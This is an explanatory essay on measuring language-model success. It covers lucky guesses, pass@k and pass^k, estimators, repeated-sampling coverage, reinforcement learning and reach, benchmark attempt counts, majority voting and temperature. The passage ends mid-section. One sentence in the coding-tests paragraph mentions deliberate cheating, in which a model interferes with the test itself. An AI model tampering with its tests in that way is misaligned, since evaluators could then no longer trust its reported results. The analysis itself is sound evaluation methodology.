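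Models also don't always guess at random. A model that picks the second option whenever it doesn't know the answer will give the same answer in every sample. Its success rate will be 100% on the questions where the second option is right, so repeated sampling alone won't reveal that it is guessing. If the tester shuffles the four options between samples, the model's success rate on each of these questions should fall to about 25%.

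Open questions leave less room for guessing, but a model can still reach the right answer in the wrong way. Suppose it splits 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, and then adds 340 and 58 to get 408. The second product should be 68 and the sum of 340 and 58 is 398, so the two mistakes cancel out. A tester who checks only the final answer will count this as a success. A tester who also reads the working would catch the mistakes, although a model's written working may not show how it actually reached the answer.

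Researchers have found that this problem can be systematic. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied how BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and it did worse on new examples designed to make the shortcuts fail. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had largely memorised a published set of questions about cause and effect. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so these findings show what can go wrong but not how often it does in 2026.

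Testers usually check a model's code by running it on a set of examples, and wrong code can pass if the examples are weak. A program that identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by four gives the right result for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but the wrong one for 1900. If the tests include only recent years, the program passes every time, and drawing more samples won't expose the error. Tests can also reject correct code. In 2023 GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, but Chen and colleagues traced the drop to a change in how it formatted its code, which the checker could not handle. Deliberate cheating, in which a model interferes with the test itself, is a different problem from passing by luck.

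The formula for guessing also covers flawed working and weak tests if we replace 1/n with f, the chance that an attempt without real competence still counts as correct:

p = q + (1 − q) × f.

Here p is the success rate the tester observes and q is the share of attempts that succeed through competence. Suppose f is 5%. If q is 60%, the observed rate is 62%, and about 3% of the correct answers are lucky. If q is 1%, the observed rate is about 6%, and 83% of the correct answers are lucky. A weak test that hardly matters for an easy task can therefore account for most of the successes on a hard one. Testers seldom know f, but they can estimate it by examining a sample of the answers that passed or by running those answers through stricter tests. When a model has succeeded only once on a hard task, they can examine that answer closely and then change the question to see whether the model succeeds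 again.

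## What does success within k attempts show?

Testers often run a model several times on the same prompt. If they run it k times, they can report pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that every attempt succeeds.

Both follow from the success rate p if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

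pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.4 and five attempts, pass@5 is about 92% and pass^5 is about 1%.

Each measure suits a different kind of work. Programmers can run many candidate programs and keep one that works, so pass@k became a standard measure for code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Pass^k became known through τ-bench, a 2024 test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. Such an agent must handle the same kind of request reliably for many people, since each failure could leave a customer with a wrongly cancelled flight or a missing refund.

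### How high a bar each measure sets

Suppose someone says that a model can solve a problem if its pass@k or pass^k is at least 1/2. For pass@k, this requires (1 − p)^k to be at most 1/2, so p must be at least 1 − 0.5^(1/k). For pass^k, p must be at least 0.5^(1/k).

| Number of attempts (k) | p needed for pass@k of one half | p needed for pass^k of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.871 |
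| 10 | 0.067 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The two thresholds in each row add up to 1 because succeeding on all k attempts means having no failures. For large k, the threshold for pass@k is about 0.69 / k, so allowing ten times as many attempts lowers it to about a tenth. The claim that a model can solve a problem because its pass@100 is above one half can therefore rest on a success rate as low as about 0.7%.

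Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, it would probably solve each of the first two at least once. It would need 139 attempts to have an even chance of solving the third. It would probably not solve any of the three ten times in a row, since even on the first the chance of that is only 0.35.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

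A tester doesn't know p, so she has to estimate pass@k from the samples she has. If c of her n samples are correct, it is tempting to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues proved that this gives an answer that is too low on average, and they recommend a different estimate:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k different samples, picked at random from the batch, are all wrong.

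Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct and the tester wants pass@5. She can choose five samples in 252 ways, and 21 of those choices contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Putting 0.3 into the original formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. This lower figure would be right if she put each sample back before picking the next, so that she could pick the same wrong answer twice.

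A smaller example shows why the first method is better on average. Suppose p is 0.5 and the tester draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. She will see no correct answers a quarter of the time, one correct answer half of the time, and two a quarter of the time. The first method gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which average to 0.75 when weighted by how often each case occurs. The other method gives 0, 0.75 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.625.

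The tempting formula's error shrinks as the number of samples grows, so a model can look better only because someone sampled it more. The recommended formula avoids this but can still be far off in a single case. It gives 1 whenever fewer than k samples are wrong, even if the model often fails. For pass^k, the same reasoning gives C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is 0 in the example because k is five and only three samples are correct.

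### Four problems and one average

A model's success rate varies across the problems in a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has four problems, and the model's success rates on them are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Success rate on the problem | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 0.999 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | less than 0.001 |
| **Mean of the four problems (pass@1 = 0.38)** | 0.69 | 0.09 |
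| **Formula applied to the mean rate** | 0.99 | 0.00006 |

The last row is wrong because it treats the benchmark as four copies of a problem with a success rate of 0.38. Ten attempts at such a problem would almost certainly include both a success and a failure. In the real benchmark, the model does well on one problem and will usually fail the hardest one ten times in a row, so using the mean rate makes pass@10 too high and pass^10 too low.

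Models A and B both average 60%, but their pass@10 and pass^10 scores are very different. Model A always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on the others, so its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 0.6. Model B succeeds 60% of the time on every prompt, so its pass@10 is above 0.999 and its pass^10 is 0.006.

Real agents fall in between. If the desktop agent built on GPT-5 had succeeded at its average rate of about 58% on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in ten attempts on nearly every task and all ten times on fewer than one task in 200. It actually succeeded at least once on 78% of tasks and all ten times on 36%. Calculating these figures requires the number of successes on each task, because the average alone doesn't determine them.

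### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised k as high as 10,000 samples per problem on tests of mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They call the share of problems solved by at least one sample "coverage", which is the same as the average pass@k.

Coverage kept rising with more attempts for almost every model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, reached 82.9% on problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs on the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. Newer models have surpassed all of these, but the same mathematics of repeated attempts applies to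 them.

A high pass@k can mean little, even when k is large. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% of the MATH problems correctly with one sample, but 57% when at least one of 10,000 samples had to be correct. On the programming problems, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts, even those about 75 times larger. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Luck may also play a part, since a model is more likely to produce a correct short number by chance than a working program.

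Brown and colleagues note that almost any model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. A claim about coverage is therefore informative only if it includes the number of samples.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This chance declines exponentially, since each extra attempt removes the same fraction of what remains. But when Brown and colleagues averaged over problems, the fraction left unsolved declined much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts removes the same fraction of what remains.

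In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts. They attribute the slower decline of the average failure rate to problems with success rates close to zero, which remain unsolved long after the others.

Even if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail falls slowly. It is 1 / (k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. For a single problem with a success rate of 0.5, the chance is only 0.2% after 9 attempts. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the number of problems near a rate p, for small p, is proportional to p^(b − 1). When b is smaller, more problems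 have rates near zero and the average falls more slowly.

When coverage rises between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, most of the newly solved problems have success rates around one in a few thousand. The rise is steady and predictable, but it comes from repeated attempts at problems the model nearly always gets wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid the word "coverage" because it suggests that each problem either is or is not solved after k attempts. In the four-problem example, a pass@10 of 0.69 doesn't identify a set of problems the model can solve, because another ten attempts at each might solve a different set.

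### Does training extend what a model can reach?

Researchers disagree about whether pass@k can settle what a model is capable of, and their main dispute is about reinforcement learning. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check, which makes the kinds of attempt that ended in a correct answer more likely. This raises the success rate on many problems, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model could not.

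Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's reasoning capacity. They count a problem as within a model's potential if any of k samples solves it. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The starting models were base models for mathematics, but those for programming and images already had some further training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. During one model's training, the share of training problems it solved with one sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within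 256 samples fell.

For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training raises a model's success rate on the first from 0.3 to 0.9 but lowers its rate on the second from 0.02 to 0.001.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Training made the model much better at the easier problem and worse at the harder one. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in success rates on individual problems. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1, and more had no successes.

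A base model might reach a correct answer by guessing. To check, researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one sample reached the answer by valid reasoning. On AIME, a harder American competition, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case.

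Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers still distort pass@k. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained 32B model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

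The two findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues looked for *at least one* valid solution to each problem, and a model may produce one valid solution among many answers that are correct by luck. Those lucky answers make its pass@k at any k higher than its chance of finding a valid solution in k attempts. But the reply depends on the judge, which is a much smaller model than the ones it grades and could be more lenient towards the more orderly working of a trained model.

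Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that training favours sound reasoning, even though it rewards only the final answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. The average score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above this average and faulty ones 0.16 below it, so training makes sound attempts more common. This explains how the success rate rises, but it doesn't show that training creates reasoning the base model never produced, because the method can only reward attempts the model has already made.

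Luck matters much more when a problem has few possible answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a success rate of 0.001 on each problem and a pass@1,024 of about 64%. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved pass@8 on the 2025 AIME by 8.3 points but pass@128 by only 1.2, and attributes the difference to the limited range of answers. On a recent set of programming problems, where guessing is much harder, the gain at k = 128 was still 5 points.

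An earlier version of the project, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), found that a trained 7B model stayed about ten points ahead of its starting model on programming problems up to k = 1,024. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that training never expands the set of problems a model can solve. But Yue and colleagues found the opposite on programming with other models, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different training methods and starting models, and either difference could matter.

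Model size may also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7B base model caught up with its trained version on AIME at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but a 32B base model never did. On logic puzzles that were probably rare in the base models' training data, reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve. The argument continues in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which claims in its full title that such training can take a model beyond its base.

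Part of the disagreement is about the word "reach". A pass@256 above one half means only that the success rate is above about 0.3%. If training lowers a rate from 2% to 0.1%, the problem drops out of reach at k = 100, but the trained model can still produce a solution. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that training often lowers the success rate on some hard problems. Whether that is a loss of capability depends on whether anyone would draw hundreds of samples and could identify the correct one.

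### Two problems solved, or five

The same choice arises for the strongest models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, built a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

In the official test, each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems at least once.

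| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

The official score is therefore 3%, while the share solved in at least one attempt is about 7% (5 out of 68). Epoch AI says that only the first is a benchmark result. The extra attempts varied in budget and set-up, so they are not k samples from one distribution, and the 7% is not a pass@k for any particular k.

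The table is more informative than either percentage. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so "Astra can solve these" is a reasonable claim on almost any reading of "can". It solved problems 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts. Those successes are secure because the proofs passed the checker, but three attempts are too few to show whether Astra would solve these problems rarely or usually. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also report that 56 of the other problems had two to five attempts each, and that all 172 of these attempts failed. If Astra had a success rate of 0.2 on a problem, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time, so the failures on any one of these problems are weak evidence that Astra can't solve it.

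Problem 1 shows that even a fixed protocol involves choices. Astra disproved the conjecture during the official run, but the tester's software had calculated the cost using the prices of an older, cheaper model. At Astra's actual prices, the attempt cost $405, so Epoch did not count it. With a $500 limit, the official score would have been at least three.

Adamczewski and Bloom divide the $300 budget for each attempt by the 3% success rate and estimate that a solution costs about $10,000. That estimate is right for trying each of the 68 problems once. A second round would probably solve the same two problems again, and so would not produce a new solution for each further $10,000. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and solved three problems that the official run did not, including problem 1.

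Runs also differed in an earlier Epoch test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice and solved six each time, but eight different problems in total. It therefore solved four problems in both runs and two more in each run alone. Its score was 13% in either run, 17% counting every problem solved at least once, and 8% counting only those solved both times. However, one run used the web app and the other used Epoch's own software.

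Companies that announce solutions to famous problems often don't disclose how many attempts they made, so readers can't estimate the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." One model's long list of failures is weak evidence about what other models can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by the end of October 2026, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

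### Someone has to recognise the correct answer

Pass@k counts a success if any of the k samples is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best sample. Without an oracle, the success rate can be much lower. With 100 samples per problem, a version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead chose the sample with the highest average probability per token, according to the model, that sample worked for 44.5%.

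Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage from precision, which is how often one can pick a correct sample out of those generated. In Lean, a computer can check each proof, so a high pass@k means that a patient user can expect to get a correct one. Software tests can also identify correct samples, but less reliably. For most questions that people ask, there is no automatic way to do this.

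The larger k is, the more likely an imperfect checker is to accept at least one wrong answer. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the checker will accept, on average, about one correct answer and one wrong one. The measured pass@100 would be about 87%, while the true value would be 63%. If the model never answered correctly, the measured figure would still be 63%.

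Checkers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software problems they used had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. On the programming benchmark, 35 of 122 problems had Python reference solutions that failed the problem's own tests. One GSM8K question had a wrong answer key. It was the only question in the set on which none of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 10,000 attempts was marked correct. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the listed answer, so it received credit for a wrong answer.

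Testers can add a second check for rare successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open research problems, with four attempts per model at each one. If a program accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before it counts towards the main score. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two of these problems in July 2026 because their checking programs were not reliable enough.

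A patient asking about a dose of medicine has nothing like a proof checker or a mathematician to tell her which answer is right. If the model's success rate on her question is 0.1, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including the right dose, but about nine of the ten answers will be wrong. She has to choose among them in some other way, perhaps by taking the most common answer.

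## What does a majority vote over samples show?

A patient who asks a model about a dose ten times and takes the most common answer is using majority voting. Software can automate this by drawing n samples for the same prompt, extracting the final answer from each, and returning the most common one. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits doses and sums better than essays.

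Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. If 5 mg appears in three of ten replies and the other seven each contain a different dose, the vote returns 5 mg. Replies without a usable answer usually don't count, and the software may break ties at random, as in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026). With random tie-breaking, a vote of two is no better than a single sample. If each sample is correct with probability p, both are correct with probability p². Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the vote then picks it half the time, so the total is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

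### How the wrong answers are spread

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. A vote of five is right if at least three of the samples are, and the probability of that is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991.

If the model's success rate is 0.4 instead, the same sum gives 0.317. The vote is then right less often than a single sample, because each sample has a 60% chance of giving the wrong answer, which therefore usually gets the majority.

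When a question has many possible answers, the vote can pick the correct one even if most samples are wrong. Suppose the model gives the correct number 30% of the time and each of ten wrong numbers 7% of the time. The correct number is much more common than any single wrong one, so it becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of samples grows.

| Samples | p = 0.9, one wrong answer | p = 0.4, one wrong answer | p = 0.3, ten wrong answers |
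|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 46% |
| 101 | more than 99.9% | 2% | more than 99.9% |

With enough samples, a majority vote tests whether the correct answer is more common than every other answer, not whether the success rate p is high. A p above 0.5 always meets this condition. Below 0.5, p must exceed the probability of the most common wrong answer, which a tester can't work out from p.

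The number of samples a vote needs depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a proof that K independent samples return the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the margin. With ten wrong answers at 7% each, γ is 0.23, and the formula guarantees 95% only at about 200 samples, although the true figure passes 99.9% much sooner. Because the formula contains the square of the margin, halving the margin means drawing four times as many samples. If the correct answer has a probability of 36% and its closest rival 34%, the vote needs nearly 5,000 samples to be right 95% of the time.

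### Samples as jurors

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows, and if it is below one half, the probability falls toward 0.

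Independence is hard to achieve among people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses and share many assumptions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. We can restore independence by considering only cases with exactly the same evidence and influences. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, so each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem's two assumptions are therefore seldom both true.

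Samples drawn in separate conversations with fresh seeds are independent, unlike jurors, because they share only the model, the prompt and the settings, which a tester holds fixed. But the competence assumption fails for models on some prompts, where p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is below one half.

Over a whole benchmark, the samples are no longer independent in this sense, because a correct answer suggests that the question is easy and that other samples will be correct too. Two models can both average 60%, with model A always succeeding on 60% of the prompts and always failing on the rest, while model B succeeds 60% of the time on every prompt. If each question has only one possible wrong answer, a vote of five leaves A at 60% and raises B to 68%, and a vote of 101 raises B to 98%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the effective number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n −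 1)r), where r is the correlation between votes. At r = 0.1, a thousand votes count as only about ten independent ones. For model A, r is 1, so any number of samples counts as one vote.

Using different models as voters doesn't guarantee independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies panels of models whose errors were correlated. As its title indicates, nine judges were equivalent to two independent votes.

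Most benchmarks mix questions on which p is above one half with questions on which it is below, so adding votes can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the two effects separately for an OpenAI model that judged whether work met a list of criteria. On the 80% of criteria where the model was usually right, voting brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the others, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The researchers had sorted the criteria by the results of the same nine runs, however. Every criterion in the second group therefore had fewer than five correct runs, which made the majority wrong by definition.

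### Voting before and after reasoning models

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They prompted models to write out their reasoning, drew 40 samples per question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% this way, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding.

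Wang and colleagues reasoned that there are often several sound ways to reach a correct answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM ignored the last 15 miles and put the distance between the stops at 40 miles. Two sampled replies reached the correct 25 miles by different routes. The researchers also found that the model was more often right when more of its samples agreed, and suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence.

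Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and their wrong answers may match each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba that can run with reasoning on or off. On MATH, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it for the 8B model, and from 30% to 49% for the 32B model. It rose on all five benchmarks for both sizes. The difference remained when Althoubi compared only problems that each mode had failed at least twice, which suggests that reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved doesn't fully explain it.

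Reasoning only slightly reduced the benefit of voting. Across eight models, a majority vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH, both for reasoning models and for the others. The gain was 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models already scored about 95% and had less room to improve. In the Qwen3 comparisons, reasoning also made close or losing votes rarer, cutting the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%.

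Agreement among samples is also a weaker sign of confidence when the samples make the same errors. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is rough because the audit used students' runs and didn't record the exact model version. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote.

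### When extra votes stop helping

Wang and colleagues advised people to start with five or ten samples, which brought most of the gain. Later studies drew many more. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH levelled off at around 128 samples. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) found that the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was still rising between 10 and 100 samples on four benchmarks.

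These results are compatible because the number of samples needed depends on how far the most common answer leads the others. On most questions the lead is large and a few samples are enough, but close questions may need hundreds. Komiyama and colleagues therefore stopped sampling once the leading answer was clear enough. On MATH, an average of three samples per question was as accurate as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. With more samples, accuracy approaches a limit, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

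Extra samples can also lower the score. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that, with modern models, the gains from sampling more level off early and sometimes reverse. It attributes the reversals to noise on questions the models had already solved. Noise may not be needed to explain the drop, since adding samples makes a vote less accurate on any question where the model's most common answer is wrong.

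### Correct answers that lose the vote

Pass@k and a majority vote can give different results on the same samples. If each sample has a 40% chance of being correct and all wrong samples give the same answer, at least one of five samples is correct 92% of the time, but the majority vote is correct 32% of the time. With more samples, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. The gap between them is the share of cases in which the model produces the correct answer but gives the wrong one more often.

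Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems, with 16 replies to each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared at least once in 87.7%. So in about 9% of cases the correct answer appeared but lost the vote, and in about 12% it never appeared. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the replies 43% of the time, although with so few problems the true share could plausibly be from 32% to 56%.

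Asking the same model again did little to close the gap. Ma and Zhang drew eight more replies and replaced the answer that had won the vote only if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, as one would expect of samples from the same distribution. When the model instead wrote eight programs to calculate the answer, the same rule corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

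Another way to recover outvoted answers is to have a scoring model grade each reply and return the highest-graded one. Unlike a vote, a good scoring model can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. Singhi and colleagues found that scoring beat voting when both methods used the same number of replies, but grading takes extra computation. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, scoring needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Scoring helped more on hard problems, nearly doubling the vote's score on the 2024 AIME competition with 256 times the computation.

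Scoring answers isn't always more accurate than a majority vote, even ignoring the extra compute it takes. Komiyama and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME. The vote was right about 85% of the time, more often than scoring models or a language model acting as judge. A perfect selector would have reached 91%.

When a scoring model beats the vote, the success may come from the scoring model rather than the model that wrote the answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, describes a strong scoring model that beat the vote but did almost no better than when it answered the questions itself. A tester can check for this by giving the scoring model the question without the candidate answers. If it does just as well, the test mostly shows what the scoring model can do. Similarly, when Ma and Zhang used a more accurate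 model to help a weak one, the combination was less accurate than a vote over the helper's own eight replies.

### One sample or the whole vote

Voting raises less doubt about whether the model deserves the credit, because the software only counts matching answers and needs no knowledge of the subject. If a vote over 101 samples is almost always right, that is because the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. But the model could do this while answering correctly only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers were spread evenly across ten alternatives. Someone who sent the prompt once would then get a wrong answer 70% of the time, so "it usually answers correctly" would be true only of the vote.

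Santorio's account of ability also treats a single reply and a majority vote differently. At p = 0.3, the claim that the model is able to answer is undefined for a single reply, because luck decides the result. Luck has almost no effect on a vote over 101 replies, so the claim comes close to being true of the model and the vote together. At p = 0.4, if only one wrong answer is possible, the vote is almost certain to fail, while a single reply is right 40% of the time, so a user would do better to ask once.

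A vote over samples from two models can be correct even when each model's own vote would be wrong. Suppose each model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, and otherwise one always answers 398 and the other always answers 418. With enough samples, each model's own vote returns its wrong answer. If the software instead draws half of its samples from each model, the correct answer gets about 40% of the votes and each wrong answer about 30%, so with enough samples the vote returns the correct answer. Under majority voting, the claim "can solve it" is then true only of the combination.

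A claim based on a majority vote should say so and give the number of samples, whether or not we count the voting software as part of the model. For example, "The model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 samples is almost always correct" is clearer than "The model can answer this", which could refer to either result.

If nine of the patient's ten replies give the same dose, the model may have a success rate of 0.9. It may also have a success rate of 0.1 and give the same wrong dose whenever it fails, which would produce the same split just as often. A tester with an answer key can tell these cases apart, but the patient can see only which dose the model gives most often.

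## How do temperature and other sampling settings change the success rate?

How often each dose appears in the patient's ten replies depends partly on the sampling settings, the rules software uses to choose each token from the model's probabilities. Changing the best-known setting, temperature, can move the success rate on a question from 0% to 30%, or from 100% to 40%.

### One choice of token

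At temperature T, softmax turns the score sᵢ of each token i into the probability

P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Since e^(s/T) is the same as e^s raised to the power 1/T, any other temperature raises each of the ordinary probabilities to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then at T = 0.5 we square them, which gives 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and divide by the total of 0.34. The results are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26.

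A temperature below 1 raises the probability of likelier tokens relative to less likely ones, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite, but no temperature above zero changes their ranking. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose the success of a reply depends on one token, such as the first digit of a dose, and there are three candidates. The table shows what happens in two cases, described here by their probabilities at T = 1. In the first, the right token has 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. In the second, the right token has 0.3 and the other two have 0.4 and 0.3.

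| Temperature | Success rate if the right token has 0.4 | Success rate if the right token has 0.3 | Chance of a success in ten samples if the right token has 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 97% |
| 2 | 37% | 32% | 98% |

If the right token has probability 0.3 and a rival token has a higher one, greedy decoding fails every time, but ten samples at temperature 1 include at least one success 97% of the time. If the right token has probability 0.4 and no rival has as much, greedy decoding always succeeds, but a single sample at temperature 1 fails 60% of the time. The model's probabilities are nearly the same in both cases. A greedy result shows whether the right token was the most likely one, but not how likely it was.

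### The most probable step and the most probable answer

Most replies depend on many token choices. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the right answer even when that answer is the most probable one overall, or reach it when another answer is more probable.

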